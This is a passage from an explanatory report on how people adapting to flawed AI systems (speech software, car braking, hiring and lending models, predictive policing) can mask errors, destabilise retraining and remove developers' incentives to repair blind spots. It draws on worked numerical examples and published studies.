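The weight *λ* is how bad one adapted call is compared with one wrong surname. If flattening an accent is a tenth as bad as a wrong surname, A scores 6.75 + 0.1 × 15 = 8.25 and B still scores 7.6, so B is now best. The choice switches at a *λ* of about 0.06, where 18 adapted calls are about as bad as one wrong surname. This is an illustration, and nobody has measured *λ* for real callers.

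Unlike the social burden, this sum leaves out the effort adapting would take for the five callers who can't do it, so they appear in it only as errors.

*Generalized Strategic Classification and the Case of Aligned Incentives* calls a task incentive-aligned if some model makes no more errors on people who have adapted than the best model makes on people who have not. The example here meets that definition, since Model A makes 6.75 errors against B's 7.6. But the system's objective in that paper counts only mistakes, so incentives can count as aligned when getting the surname right benefits both sides but takes effort only from the callers.

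### Does the model forget how people used to speak?

Retraining on adapted callers may make the software worse for callers who still speak as before. A recent result suggests that this depends on whether those callers become rare or disappear altogether.

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, studied what happens when a model's influence is strong, where the earlier guarantee fails. He assumes that part of the outcome doesn't depend on the model. For a video site that predicts how long people will watch each video, this part might be the video's quality. The model influences the rest, since the site shows a video more prominently if it predicts a long watch time. For a case with features *X*, the average outcome is

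*α* × *f*\*(*X*) + *β* × *f*ₜ(*X*)

where *f*\* is the stable signal, *f*ₜ is the current model's prediction, and *α* and *β* are the strengths of the two influences. (This *β* is unrelated to the smoothness constant above.) The developer retrains with *regularization*, a penalty of size *δ* on large predictions. Each round then gives

*f*ₜ₊₁ = (*α* *f*\* + *β* *f*ₜ) / (1 + *δ*)

Each round of retraining mixes in some of the signal and, if the penalty *δ* is large enough, shrinks the old model's contribution. The predictions converge to *α*/(1 + *δ* − *β*) times the signal whenever *β* lies between −(1 + *δ*) and 1 + *δ*. A developer can meet this condition for any positive *β* by making *δ* large enough.

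Suppose, for example, that one video has quality 1, another has quality 0.5, and the first model has them the wrong way round. Let *α* be 0.2 and *β* be 1.2, so that the model has six times the influence of quality, and let *δ* be 1.

| Round | Prediction for the better video | Prediction for the worse video |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.31 |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.19 |
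| Limit | 0.25 | 0.125 |

By the fifth round, the better video is ahead. Without the penalty, both predictions would grow without limit and the worse video would stay ahead.

With repeated retraining, the predictions converge to a quarter of each video's quality. Hardt describes this as converging to the signal's *direction*, since the predictions are too small but still in the right proportions. A developer can recover the correct scale by comparing successive rounds. The error matters little for a site that only needs to rank videos, because the ranking is still correct, but it could matter a lot for a car that brakes when a prediction exceeds a fixed threshold.

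Even the ranking is reliable only if the model influences every case equally. Suppose *α* is still 0.2, but *β* is 0.5 for an item of quality 1 and 0.8 for one of quality 0.6. With no penalty, the predictions settle at 0.4 and 0.6, which reverses the correct order. A penalty of *δ* = 1 restores the order, but the predictions settle at 0.13 and 0.10, which are still too close together. Uneven influence is probably normal, since people differ in how easily they can adapt.

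### Rare callers and missing callers

Hardt's result allows deployment to change people's features so that each kind of case appears more or less often, by any amount, as long as no existing kind disappears and no new kind appears. Researchers call this condition *common support*.

In this theory, the model's prediction for each kind of case can be set separately, so making one kind rarer doesn't change the best prediction for it. If accented calls become a tenth as common, they contribute a tenth as much to the total error, but the same prediction still minimizes that contribution. If they disappear, they contribute nothing whatever the model predicts, so training no longer favors any particular prediction for them.

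Adaptation to a detector fits this picture fairly well. A caller who flattens her accent changes how she pronounces her surname, but the surname stays the same. As long as each sound still stands for the same name, her adaptation changes only how often the software receives each sound. In selection, where unqualified people adapt too, the features also become weaker evidence of ability, and this change is not guaranteed to follow Hardt's formula.

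Model A beat B in the telephone example, even though the five callers who couldn't adapt were still in the data, because limited model capacity forced the developer to choose between doing well on common speech and doing well on accented speech. Suppose a larger model, C, could match A on common speech and B on accented speech, with error rates of 5% and 10%. On the calls collected under A, C would make 5.25 errors per 100, compared with A's 6.75. A developer retraining on those calls would choose C, even though only one call in 20 still has the accent.

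With C in place, flattening an accent saves a caller only five errors per 100 calls, so the 15 callers may stop doing it. Errors would then rise to 6, instead of the 5.25 the developer expected. No caller would be worse off, and the 15 would no longer have to put on an accent, even though the rise looks like a fault in the new model. The 15 might instead carry on out of habit, as some people in China did after their tracking devices came off. The basic theory rules this out because it assumes that people respond to each model as if it were the first one they had met.

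The other reason rarity can hurt is that data are limited. Under A, 10,000 recorded calls would include about 500 with the accent, compared with 2,000 if nobody had adapted. That may be enough to learn from, but if only one caller in 10,000 still had the accent, the developer would have a single recording. Hardt's analysis of models that learn from one case at a time requires a stronger assumption than common support. Cases must keep a minimum amount of variation in every direction in which they can differ, and the guarantee weakens as that minimum shrinks.

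If the five remaining callers stop calling, A and C both make five errors per 100 calls. The developer then has no reason in the data to prefer C, however many calls it records or however large a model it trains. How the software would handle an accented caller depends on how it happens to generalize from other callers. The same would hold for pedestrians if all of them stopped going out after dark.

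In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) study a related problem, in which a developer trains a model on an app's existing users and wants to know how well it will work for everyone who might use the app, when both groups react to the model's predictions. In the worst case, existing users behave as predicted and everyone else does the opposite. They prove limits on how wrong the developer can be, and find a trade-off between changing the world with a model and learning from that world.

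People can also stay in the data while their outcomes go missing. A lender sees every application but learns only whether the people it accepted repaid. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) proves that this can ruin retraining even when nobody adapts. In its example, there are two kinds of applicant, and all of them would repay. The starting model happens to accept only one kind, a tenth of the total. Because the lender sees repayments only from that kind, retraining makes the model's preference for them as strong as its limits allow. With everyone's outcomes, the model would have learned to treat both kinds alike.

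One proposed method is to assume the worst about refused applicants within a plausible range, and to narrow that range using similar people whom the lender accepted. In a lending simulation based on American credit scores, this came closer than any alternative tested, including training on accepted applicants alone, to the model that full information would have produced. The lender needs some idea of how quickly repayment changes from one kind of applicant to the next, which it can't learn from accepted applicants alone. One way to find out is to accept a few people at random.

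A telephone company is in a better position than a lender because it can pay someone to listen to the calls its software got wrong, although it can't do that for people who never called.

### Outside changes and unstable loops

Callers also change for reasons unrelated to the software, such as when a company starts serving a new region. *Partially Performative Prediction* (Lee and Zrnic, 2026) models the data as a mixture of one part that responds to the model and another that changes on its own. If at least a share *a* of the data never responds, the limit on *ε* for retraining to work rises from *γ*/*β* to *γ*/((1 − *a*)*β*). For example, if half the population never responds, retraining still works when the other half responds up to twice as strongly as the original limit allows.

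A simulation based on credit card customers included a group whose behavior didn't respond to the model, representing people who don't try to improve their scores. When this group's features stayed the same from round to round, the retrained models stayed closer to the stable model if the group was a larger share of the population. When the group's features changed at random each round, a larger share made the results worse, because each new model was fitted to a population that had already changed.

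People who can't adapt may therefore stabilize a system that would otherwise keep changing in response to everyone else, but they may not benefit from that stability. The five callers in the telephone example never change how they speak, and model A is stable even though it misunderstands them in 40% of their calls.

When responses are too strong for ordinary retraining, a better search method may not find a stable model either. In *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) prove that once *εβ*/*γ* is even slightly above 1, finding a stable model to sufficient precision is in general as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a game, a problem for which computer scientists expect no efficient method. This holds even with squared error and linear responses. They also warn that adding enough regularization to force the ratio below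 1 can eliminate the meaningful equilibria. Hardt also relies on regularization, but his extra assumptions about how outcomes respond ensure that it preserves the signal's direction.

*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) avoids the problem by using a mixture of models instead of a single one. The developer keeps the successive versions that a standard learning algorithm produces and picks one at random for each use. The paper proves that for suitable algorithms this mixture becomes stable, meaning that no single model would have done better on the data the mixture produced. The proof needs no assumption about how people respond. In the example where retraining flips between 0 and 1 forever, a mixture of predictions just above and just below 1/2 is very nearly stable.

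This suits a developer who wants the cycle of adaptation and retraining to stabilize, but it makes adapting harder. A caller who has learned how to say her name to one version of the software may reach a different version the next time she calls.

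## Does adaptation hide failures from developers?

Adaptation can halve the error rate a developer measures even though the system hasn't improved. The developer has to look for the failure, but can still find it because people who adapt leave traces and some complain in public.

Suppose a system encounters 10,000 different people in a month. It misses 20% of the 1,000 who fall in a blind spot and 1% of everyone else. The table shows what happens if 800 of those 1,000 adapt, which lowers their miss rate to 1%, or if the same 800 stay away.

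| | Encounters | Misses in the blind spot | Misses elsewhere | Overall miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody adapts | 10,000 | 200 | 90 | 2.9% |
| 800 adapt | 10,000 | 48 | 90 | 1.4% |
| 800 stay away | 9,200 | 40 | 90 | 1.4% |

The miss rate halves either way, and the developer could easily attribute the drop to its latest update. Performative risk falls too, since it counts only errors on the people who turn up. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a review of 84 works on performative prediction, describes the extreme case of staying away, in which a group shrinks with each round of training until it disappears from the data.

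Breaking the errors down by group helps, but the result depends on how the developer defines the group. If the developer sorts calls by how the caller sounds, it still finds a 20% miss rate among accented callers, but it now has 200 such calls instead of 1,000, so the margin of error grows from about 2.5 percentage points to 5.5. If it sorts callers by where they grew up, it finds 48 misses among 1,000 people, most of whom have adapted. That 4.8% miss rate looks like a modest gap that is closing.

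### Misses that nobody records

The table also assumes that the developer knows about every miss. A system can't log a person it failed to detect, so someone else has to notice. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes the route into a public incident database as a series of filters. The harm has to be detectable, someone has to recognize it as an AI failure, a record has to survive, and the record has to reach someone who reports it. The database then has to pick up the report and count it as in scope. If each of the first four filters let through half of the misses that reached it, the 290 misses would lead to about 18 reports, and the 138 to about nine.

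Half is probably too high an estimate for non-users. A pedestrian who jumps out of the way sees a careless driver and doesn't know whether the car had braking software or what it detected. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) mentions that the US road safety agency runs a portal for reporting vehicle defects, but the pedestrian would have to know that there was a defect. AI companies' own forms are also a poor fit. *FLARE-AI* (2026) examined several, including one from Google for security vulnerabilities and one from OpenAI for content that breaks its policies.

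Most misses also hurt nobody. If one miss in 100 injures someone, 290 misses cause about three injuries and 138 cause about one, and nobody could recognize a blind spot from a single injury. Other high-risk industries address this by collecting reports of near misses. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) found no widely adopted system for doing so with AI. The European Union's definition of a serious incident excludes near misses. The European Commission's reporting template covers harm to users, while the OECD's covers harm to a wider range of people.

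Even when a complaint reaches the right office, the developer may not learn that it is part of a pattern. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) traced what would happen to a citizen's complaint about one municipality's algorithm. Staff would pass it to the caseworker responsible, and according to the system's documentation, nobody tracked error metrics. The municipality might therefore correct each case separately without noticing that the same kind of person kept complaining.

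Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, compared 1,901 AI incidents with the securities filings of the companies involved, and found that the companies had reported fewer than 2% of the incidents. The low figure isn't surprising, because those filings exist to inform investors, but it means that outsiders can't rely on them to find blind spots.

Public databases of AI incidents depend on journalists and a few volunteers. According to *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025), four named people submitted half of the reports in the AI Incident Database, one of the largest. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) looked at 1,331 incidents involving children and found that every account came from someone other than the child, such as a journalist, a litigant or a regulator. It also warns that harms that build up slowly rarely produce an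 event that anyone reports. Having to repeat one's surname on every call for ten years is a harm of that kind.

Official tests could catch failures that complaints miss, but not if the test dummy always wears the same clothes, as it did in the test behind the Honda CR-V's "advanced" rating.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

In hiring and lending, a wrong refusal leaves no evidence that it was wrong. Researchers call this the *selective labels problem*, after *The Selective Labels Problem* by Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017). The paper's main example was bail, where a court can find out whether a defendant returns for trial only if the judge releases them. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes the problem as pervasive beyond criminal justice, especially where earlier decisions screen people in or out.

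The uncertainty can be large. Suppose a bank accepts 600 of 1,000 applicants and 90% of them repay. Anywhere from none to all of the 400 rejected applicants would have repaid, so between 54% and 94% of all applicants are good borrowers. If the bank accepts 40 of the 400 at random and 30 repay, its best estimate becomes 84%, give or take about five points. Without an experiment like this, the bank needs assumptions to narrow the range. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gets only a range of possible answers when the decision-makers knew things that the data don't include. To get a single answer, it has to assume that, among people with the same recorded features, the chance of being selected is unrelated to the outcome.

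Lakkaraju and colleagues proposed a method called *contraction*, which uses the fact that some judges are more lenient than others. Suppose one judge releases 90% of defendants and another releases 80%. The researcher takes the people the lenient judge released, whose outcomes are known, and has the model pick more of them to detain until only 80% of that judge's defendants remain free. The model has done better than the stricter judge if fewer of the people it leaves free miss their trial than of those the stricter judge released. This works only if both judges get similar cases, and it can't test the model's decisions about people whom even the lenient judge detained. It would also fail in a labor market where every employer used the same screening software, because no employer would be more lenient than the others.

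A model tested only on selected people can look accurate even if it does worse than chance on everyone else. Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026), in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, studied models that read electrocardiograms (ECGs) to find patients with blocked heart arteries. Doctors confirm the diagnosis with an invasive test that few patients receive. The study measured accuracy as the chance that a model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen patient with the bad outcome than to one without it, so guessing gives 0.5. Three models scored between 0.74 and 0.77 among tested patients but between 0.38 and 0.48 among untested patients, where they more often gave the higher risk score to the patient without the bad outcome.

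An invented example shows how that can happen. Of 1,000 patients with a normal ECG, 100 have a form of the disease that an ECG can't show. Doctors test 90 of those 100 because of their symptoms, along with 45 of the 900 healthy patients, so two-thirds of the tested patients with a normal ECG are ill. Another 1,000 patients have an abnormal ECG. Of these, 40% are ill, and doctors test nearly all of them. A model trained only on tested patients will therefore predict a higher risk for a normal ECG than for an abnormal one. Yet only about 1% of the untested patients with a normal ECG are ill.

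The two accuracy figures are not strictly comparable, because Schubert and colleagues had to use different outcomes for tested and untested patients. The outcome was whether surgeons reopened or bypassed an artery for tested patients, and whether they had a serious heart problem or died within 30 days for untested ones. But models trained only on forms of the disease that an ECG does show still scored about 0.7 among untested patients, which supports the explanation.

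Adaptation makes the problem worse in hiring. Suppose software wrongly rejects ten suitable applicants, and six of them reapply with the phrases it rewards, get hired and do well. The employer now has six more good employees whose résumés contain those phrases, and still knows nothing about the other four. Its records make the software look better than before. (The four would have been just as invisible if nobody had adapted, so adaptation isn't the root of the problem.)

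### Traces that adaptation leaves

When a caller says her surname three times, more slowly each time, the company has three recordings that strongly suggest the first attempt failed. Developers can learn from such workarounds. In 2019, Amazon engineers described a system for the voice assistant Alexa that finds requests people rephrased after a failure and learns to treat the original wording like the wording that worked. But Alexa's customers chose to use it, unlike the people this report is about, and the method corrects individual phrases without showing who has to rephrase most often.

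Other kinds of adaptation should be visible too. An employer could notice that the same phrase has appeared in a tenth of its applications since spring. A lender could notice a jump in phone calls among people about to apply for a loan, like the one researchers produced in Nairobi when they showed people the scoring rule. But these signs are ambiguous, because the phrase may come from a popular writing tool and the caller may have a bad line. If people learned to adapt before their first recorded call, there is no earlier behavior to compare, and people who stay away are missing from the data.

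Developers have more often learned of blind spots because someone made them public. As a graduate student at MIT, Joy Buolamwini found that face-tracking software did not detect her dark-skinned face until she put on a white mask. The software would have registered the masked face as a successful detection, so the workaround alone would not have alerted its developers. But it led her to audit commercial face analysis products, and the results she published reached the companies. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research showing that AI providers narrowed their error gaps after an independent audit made those gaps public.

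Google is a partial exception. Several of its researchers helped run the diary study on voice technology, so the company had direct evidence of workarounds, but only because the researchers had asked about them. By then, the 2020 comparison of five commercial systems, including Google's, had already made the problem public.

Harm to non-users does reach the incident databases. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) analyzed 962 incidents and found that 39% harmed members of the public, people going about ordinary activities they couldn't opt out of, while 35% harmed users. These shares mostly reflect what journalists find newsworthy. In one of the cases, Detroit's police changed how they use facial recognition, but only after three false arrests and a successful lawsuit. A man who takes a longer way home because his ankle monitor might misreport him is unlikely to make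 the news, so the databases probably don't record his detour.

Publicity doesn't guarantee a fix either. Of the 163 reports that the database had labeled as responses from a developer or deployer, Richards and colleagues found that 97% were not official responses at all. When hospitals found that software for predicting sepsis made far more errors than advertised, a spokesperson for the developer pointed out that customers could tailor it to their own practice. Manufacturers have had public evidence about reflective clothing since the IIHS tests, and ADAC still found the problem in nearly all the cars it tested in 2026. (Cars take years to develop, so this may be slowness rather than indifference.)

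Adaptation probably hides failures from developers who track only error rates and complaints. It hides much less from developers who study how people behave around the system, but nobody has counted how many do.

### Running the current system on old data

The easiest check is to run today's model on data from before anyone adapted to it. A telephone company may have recordings of customers talking to human operators. In the example above, the model would miss 2.9% of the old cases and 1.4% of the current ones. The 1.5-point difference would be the part of its apparent success that came from people adapting or staying away.

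This needs old data with known correct answers, and it assumes that nothing else has changed. As Lee and Zrnic point out, the model alone rarely causes real shifts. Fewer accented recordings could mean that callers adapted, gave up or moved away, or that the company changed its microphones. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (2026) shows that shifts with different causes can look alike statistically but need different remedies. In *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) address part of this problem by reproducing an observed shift on older data with known answers. They handle changes in the population separately from faults in the data, which would help with a change of microphones but wouldn't distinguish callers who adapted from callers who moved away.

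Sometimes the system changes the outcome it predicts, as when an alarm leads doctors to treat a patient who then recovers. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2024) shows that the hospital then can't use current records alone to estimate what the risk would be without the alarm. It needs either a randomized experiment or another variable, measured before and after deployment, that accounts for the alarm's whole effect.

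If the alarm affects outcomes only by changing treatment, that variable is treatment. The hospital uses current records to learn how outcomes depend on a patient's condition and treatment. It then applies what it learns to earlier patients, whose doctors chose treatments without the alarm, and averages over patients with similar conditions. For adaptation, the variable would have to capture how people adapt, such as how fast they speak, and the developer would need to have recorded it before knowing it mattered.

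### Testing people who have not adapted

Developers can also recruit people they suspect the system handles poorly and test it on their ordinary behavior. The 2020 speech recognition study did this almost by accident, because it used recordings of people talking to human interviewers. Crash tests also avoid the effects of adaptation because they use dummies, which don't change their behavior.

However, developers won't test a case, such as a wheelchair moving backward, until someone has thought of it. Volunteers may also speak more carefully when they know software is listening, so it is better to record them talking to each other. People who have given up on a service are less likely to answer an invitation from the company that runs it.

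### Withholding the system from some people

Medical researchers have developed a more rigorous method for systems that affect their own data. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) uses the example of a score that estimates the risk of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. Doctors give aspirin to women with high scores, so fewer of them fall ill. A model retrained on the results would wrongly classify these women as low-risk.

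The proposed remedy is a *holdout set*, a random group of patients for whom nobody calculates the score, so doctors treat them without it. The hospital then retrains the model only on that group. Patients who had a score but no treatment can't replace the holdout set, since doctors left them untreated partly because their scores were low.

Patients in the holdout set don't benefit from the score, so the set should be no larger than necessary. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the total cost of this approach can grow in proportion to *N*^(2/3) for a population of *N*. At that rate, ten times as many patients would raise the total cost about 4.6 times and cut the cost per patient by more than half.

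Consent is a difficulty with holdout sets. In *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (2024), Chislett, Aslett and colleagues compare sets made up of random patients, whole hospitals or areas, and volunteers. Volunteers can agree to go without the model's predictions, but they are seldom typical of other patients, so a model trained on their data may work less well for everyone else. In some cases the risk of harm may rule out a holdout set even with consent.

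Adaptation is also hard to measure because people adapt before the system acts. A caller who expects software has already flattened her accent by the time a human operator picks up. To measure the effect, the company would have to withdraw the software from a whole region, tell people so, and wait for old habits to fade. It would then have to separate the effect from ordinary differences between regions. Researchers studying AI assessment avoided the wait by randomly assigning participants to be told that either an AI or a person would judge them. An employer could do the same, as long as it told the truth.

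For automatic braking, the method is dangerous, and it is also useless because pedestrians can't see which cars have the software switched off and would dress the same for all of them.

### Detecting a shift that the model caused

Many developers run software that raises an alarm when a model's data or errors change. In *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024), Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues simulated streams of data in which a model's predictions changed which cases arrived next, and tested two standard alarms on them. The alarm that detects rising errors never went off, because the feedback made errors rarer. This simulated result resembles the masked error in the opening example. The alarm that monitors the data worked well with one of the two simple models tested, but it can't distinguish a shift caused by the model from any other.

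Developers can run an experiment to test whether a system's decisions are changing who applies. A lender, for example, could divide applicants into two income bands, approve everyone in one and refuse everyone in the other, then swap the bands every few weeks. If applications repeatedly rise in whichever band is being approved, the decisions are changing who applies, since an outside cause such as a recession would be unlikely to follow the swaps.

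In simulations, this method reliably detected model-caused shifts unless they were weak, and it raised false alarms in at most 20% of runs. It failed completely on credit card data in which only 0.17% of cases were fraudulent, so it may also miss blind spots if they are similarly rare. It also has to run before people finish adapting, because afterward there is no ongoing change to detect. Nobody has tried it on real feedback.

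The method's main drawback is that it requires making wrong decisions on purpose. An advertiser might accept that for a few weeks, but a car manufacturer can't have its cars ignore every second group of pedestrians to test whether they start dressing differently.

### Asking people

Surveys need no access to the model and put nobody at risk. Of these methods, only surveys can reach people who have stopped calling, applying or going out. A telephone company could ask a random sample of the local population, rather than its callers, whether they have changed how they speak to its software, how much effort that takes, and whether they have ever given up.

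People's answers about how they adapt would show their effort better than the system's errors. They don't know what the system recorded, so they may think a change helped when it did nothing. Someone who has spoken carefully to machines for years may no longer notice doing it. With a microphone and little more than an afternoon, a developer can check for both problems by playing the same person's ordinary and careful speech to its software and counting the errors in each.

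## Does adaptation make the failures permanent?

A company can know about a blind spot and leave it unfixed for years. Adaptation makes this more likely, mainly by reducing what the company would gain from fixing it. A blind spot can also last because the people it affects disappear from the training data, or because everyone comes to see adapting as those people's responsibility. All three effects can be reversed, some more easily than others.

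### Badly served people leave

Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, modeled a service that people can quit. In each round some users stay, newcomers join them, and the developer retrains on whoever is there. For each group,

users next round = users now × share who stay + newcomers

The share who stay falls as the model's errors on that group rise.

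Suppose 100 people from each of two groups join every month, and the share who quit each month equals the group's error rate. A group with a 5% error rate settles at 2,000 users, because 100 then leave each month as 100 join. A group with a 20% error rate settles at 500. The first group then supplies four-fifths of the data, even though both groups join at the same rate. If retraining on that data changes the error rates to 4% and 25%, the groups move toward 2,500 and 400 users.

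The groups can start out equal. In one of the paper's examples, the model has to output a single number, and one group wants −1 while the other wants +1. Zero serves them equally well. But if one group happens to reach 51% of users, the best single number moves slightly toward the one that group wants, and under the paper's assumptions the group's lead then grows by about a tenth each round. This kind of instability occurs only when serving one group better means serving the other worse, so a model that can serve both groups well avoids it.

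Hashimoto and colleagues also ran an experiment with autocomplete software. They trained simple models on 366,361 tweets, varying the share written in African American English from 10% to 90%. Then 1,000 crowd workers each used one of the models to retype tweets in one of two dialects, and said how satisfied they were and whether they would keep using it. The researchers simulated changes in the user base from these answers, so nobody actually quit. The workers were also copying tweets in an assigned dialect rather than writing in their own.

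The proposed remedy is to minimize the loss of the worst-served group, without needing to know who belongs to which group. In practice, training ignores every case whose loss is below a cutoff *η* and minimizes

average of (loss − *η*)² over the remaining cases

The ignored cases count as zero. If *η* is 0.2, a case with a loss of 0.6 counts 16 times as much as one with a loss of 0.3. In the simulation, this weighting raised the minority group's median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5 and the share who would stay from 70% to 85%, but left the majority slightly worse off.

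The method has trouble distinguishing a badly served minority from noisy or malicious data, and Hashimoto and colleagues call it unsuitable for decisions about loans, crime or admissions. It also does nothing for people who have adapted. A caller who flattens her accent has a low loss, so she gets no weight in training, however much effort the call took. Her ordinary speech is also missing from the data, though Hardt's convergence result suggests that retraining can handle this as long as some people keep speaking as before.

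A later study, *Stay or Stray* (Shashidhar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), found the expected pattern of departures in about 410 million interactions on a commercial music platform. Close to half of the listeners who mostly chose niche music stopped using the platform for at least 30 days, compared with about a quarter of those who mostly chose popular music. The niche listeners may simply have been less attached to the service, so these figures don't show that retraining drove them away. The researchers also fitted their own model to the data and simulated what would follow. In the simulation, the niche listeners dropped out.

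Their theory also describes when both groups stay. The system can learn to serve both if they are easy to tell apart. If they are hard to tell apart, the minority leaves once the majority's share passes a threshold, which moves as people join and leave. In one simulation, both groups grew at first, so a developer who checked early would have seen no problem, but the trend later reversed and the minority disappeared.

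As in the earlier telephone example, retraining can settle on a stable model that still serves one group worse. *Addressing Polarization and Unfairness in Performative Prediction* (2024) gives an example where such a model is 100% accurate for one group and 88% for the other.

All of this concerns users, who can quit. The mechanism also applies fairly well to callers, who can hang up, and applicants, who can stop applying. It applies less well to pedestrians, since most of them have to keep using the street. A car's cameras may still film the people its software misses, but someone has to review the footage to find them.

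### The system decides where to look

People can also be missing from the data because the system never observed them. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) studies software that uses crime records to direct police patrols.

The model uses an urn of balls labeled A or B, which stand for two areas. Each day the police draw a ball, put it back and patrol the area on its label. If they find a crime there, they add another ball with the same label. An area with more balls gets more patrols, which lead to more recorded crime and so to more balls.

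If a patrol finds crime 10% of the time in area A and 11% of the time in area B, B eventually gets all the patrols, although a split in proportion to crime would give it 52%. If the two rates are equal, the final split is random and depends on how much recorded crime each area started with, so old records can keep influencing patrols indefinitely.

Residents also report crimes, whether or not the police are nearby. If reports and patrol discoveries have equal weight, the paper's formula gives B 53.6% of patrols in this example, which is close to the correct 52.4%. But this assumes residents of both areas report crime at its true rate. The distortion is larger when crime rates differ more, which is when the software would be most useful.

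Ensign and colleagues propose leaving some discovered crimes out of the data. If 90% of patrols go to A, the police would leave out 90% of the crimes they discover there and 10% of those they discover in B. In simulations, the patrols then moved toward the true crime rates. The correction is easy to make because it changes only the software's input data.

The best field evidence comes from Los Angeles, where police received patrol maps drawn up by either an algorithm or a human analyst, chosen at random each day. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) found no significant difference in the ethnic makeup of arrests between algorithm days and analyst days. The algorithm used reported burglaries and car crimes, not arrests, so the feedback loop that most worried Ensign and colleagues was largely absent. The trial also could not test for slow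 feedback, because both kinds of day added to the same crime records and a bias that built up over months could have affected both.

(According to R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing, Part 6*, several authors of the 2015 study that first reported these trials had a financial stake in PredPol, the company selling the software. Brantingham and Mohler were among that study's authors.)

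Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, simulated 300 days of patrols using Baltimore's crime records. Feedback loops appeared both with predictive software and with the older practice of sending officers to recent hot spots. The software was fairer on average, though the researchers warn that a longer run could change this. In some settings, the loop sent more police to white neighborhoods, the opposite of what earlier work on Oakland had found. So a feedback loop can make an error last, and it may not be obvious in advance whom the error will affect.

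None of these studies followed a complete loop in the real world. *Human-AI Coevolution* (2023) explains that this would require recording, in every round, what a system recommended, how people reacted and how the developer retrained it.

The strongest reply to the data-loss argument is that a developer can look for the missing people and may profit from doing so. Li, Raymond and Bergman (2024), in *Hiring as Exploration*, tested this on past applications to a large American company. They compared an ordinary résumé-screening model with one that gave applicants extra credit when its predictions about them were uncertain.

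| Who chose the interviewees | Black or Hispanic share | Estimated share later hired |
|---|---|---|
| Company's recruiters | 9.4% | 10% |
| Ordinary model | 4.2% | 32% |
| Exploring model | 24.3% | 27% |

The exploring model's hiring success rate was five percentage points lower than the ordinary model's, but still far higher than the recruiters'. These figures are estimates because of the selective labels problem. The models could also learn only from people the company had interviewed, so the test was not a full trial of exploration.

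### Repair stops paying

Recovering the missing data doesn't help if nobody wants to pay for the repair. Adaptation can remove the reason to pay, as in the telephone example, where 20 of every 100 callers had an accent and 15 of them learned to flatten it.

Suppose the company gets a million calls a year, each wrong surname costs it $5 in staff time, and the larger model that handles both kinds of speech well costs $100,000.

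| Per year | Before anyone adapts | After 15 of the 20 adapt |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong surnames, current software | 120,000 | 67,500 |
| Wrong surnames, larger model | 60,000 | 60,000 |
| Company's saving from the repair | $300,000 | $37,500 |
| Calls in which someone can stop adapting | 0 | 150,000 |

(The second column assumes that callers go back to their ordinary accents once the larger model is in place.)

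Before callers adapt, the repair pays for itself three times over in a year. After they adapt, it loses money in the first year, even though the software is no better. If a caller's effort to flatten an accent is valued at 50 cents, the repair would also save callers $75,000. The total benefit of $112,500 still exceeds the cost, but the company receives only a third of it.

A company therefore has a good reason to fix the problem if it finds it in the first month, but it may not if it finds it three years later.

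There is no direct evidence of a company dropping a repair because the public had adapted. Such evidence would be hard to get because companies seldom publish the repairs they decide against. *Understanding Decision Subjects' Engagement with and Perceived Fairness of AI Models* (2024) reports the closest experiment, in which giving people a chance to improve their qualifications kept them using a model that was unfair to their group. The paper suggests that this could "buy the system developers some time" to make the model fairer. It could equally remove the pressure to do so. The model in the experiment never changed, so the results don't show which is more likely.

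Even without adaptation, developers often have little incentive to fix failures that affect non-users. The buyer of a car pays for its braking software, but pedestrians get most of the benefit.

Ratings, competition and liability can all restore manufacturers' incentive to fix these failures. Ratings are the best suited to this problem because a car that fails to detect the test dummy loses points no matter how carefully real pedestrians dress. IIHS began rating cars on nighttime pedestrian braking in 2022, and the cars that AAA tested in 2025 did much better at night than those it tested in 2019. Better sensors probably contributed too. Ratings also encourage manufacturers to fix only what the test covers, and the improvement AAA found was with a dummy in ordinary clothing.

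Competition corrects errors when the people who suffer from them can go elsewhere. A bank's customers can move to another bank, but a pedestrian can't choose which car comes down the road. Hiring is in between. Applicants can't choose the screening software, but an employer gains by finding good people its rivals overlook, as the hiring results suggest. Trivedi and colleagues argue that competition rewards cooperative behavior only under certain conditions, such as repeated dealings between parties who can identify each other and punish bad conduct. A single encounter between a car and a pedestrian doesn't satisfy those conditions.

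Liability for injuries makes a company pay for the harm that remains after people adapt, but not for the effort of adapting. If adaptation prevents nine injuries in ten, it also prevents nine claims in ten. A large award for the tenth injury could still be enough to make the company fix the system. The company may also argue that the injured person should have taken more care. That argument is easier to make once most people do.

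### Custom hardens into duty

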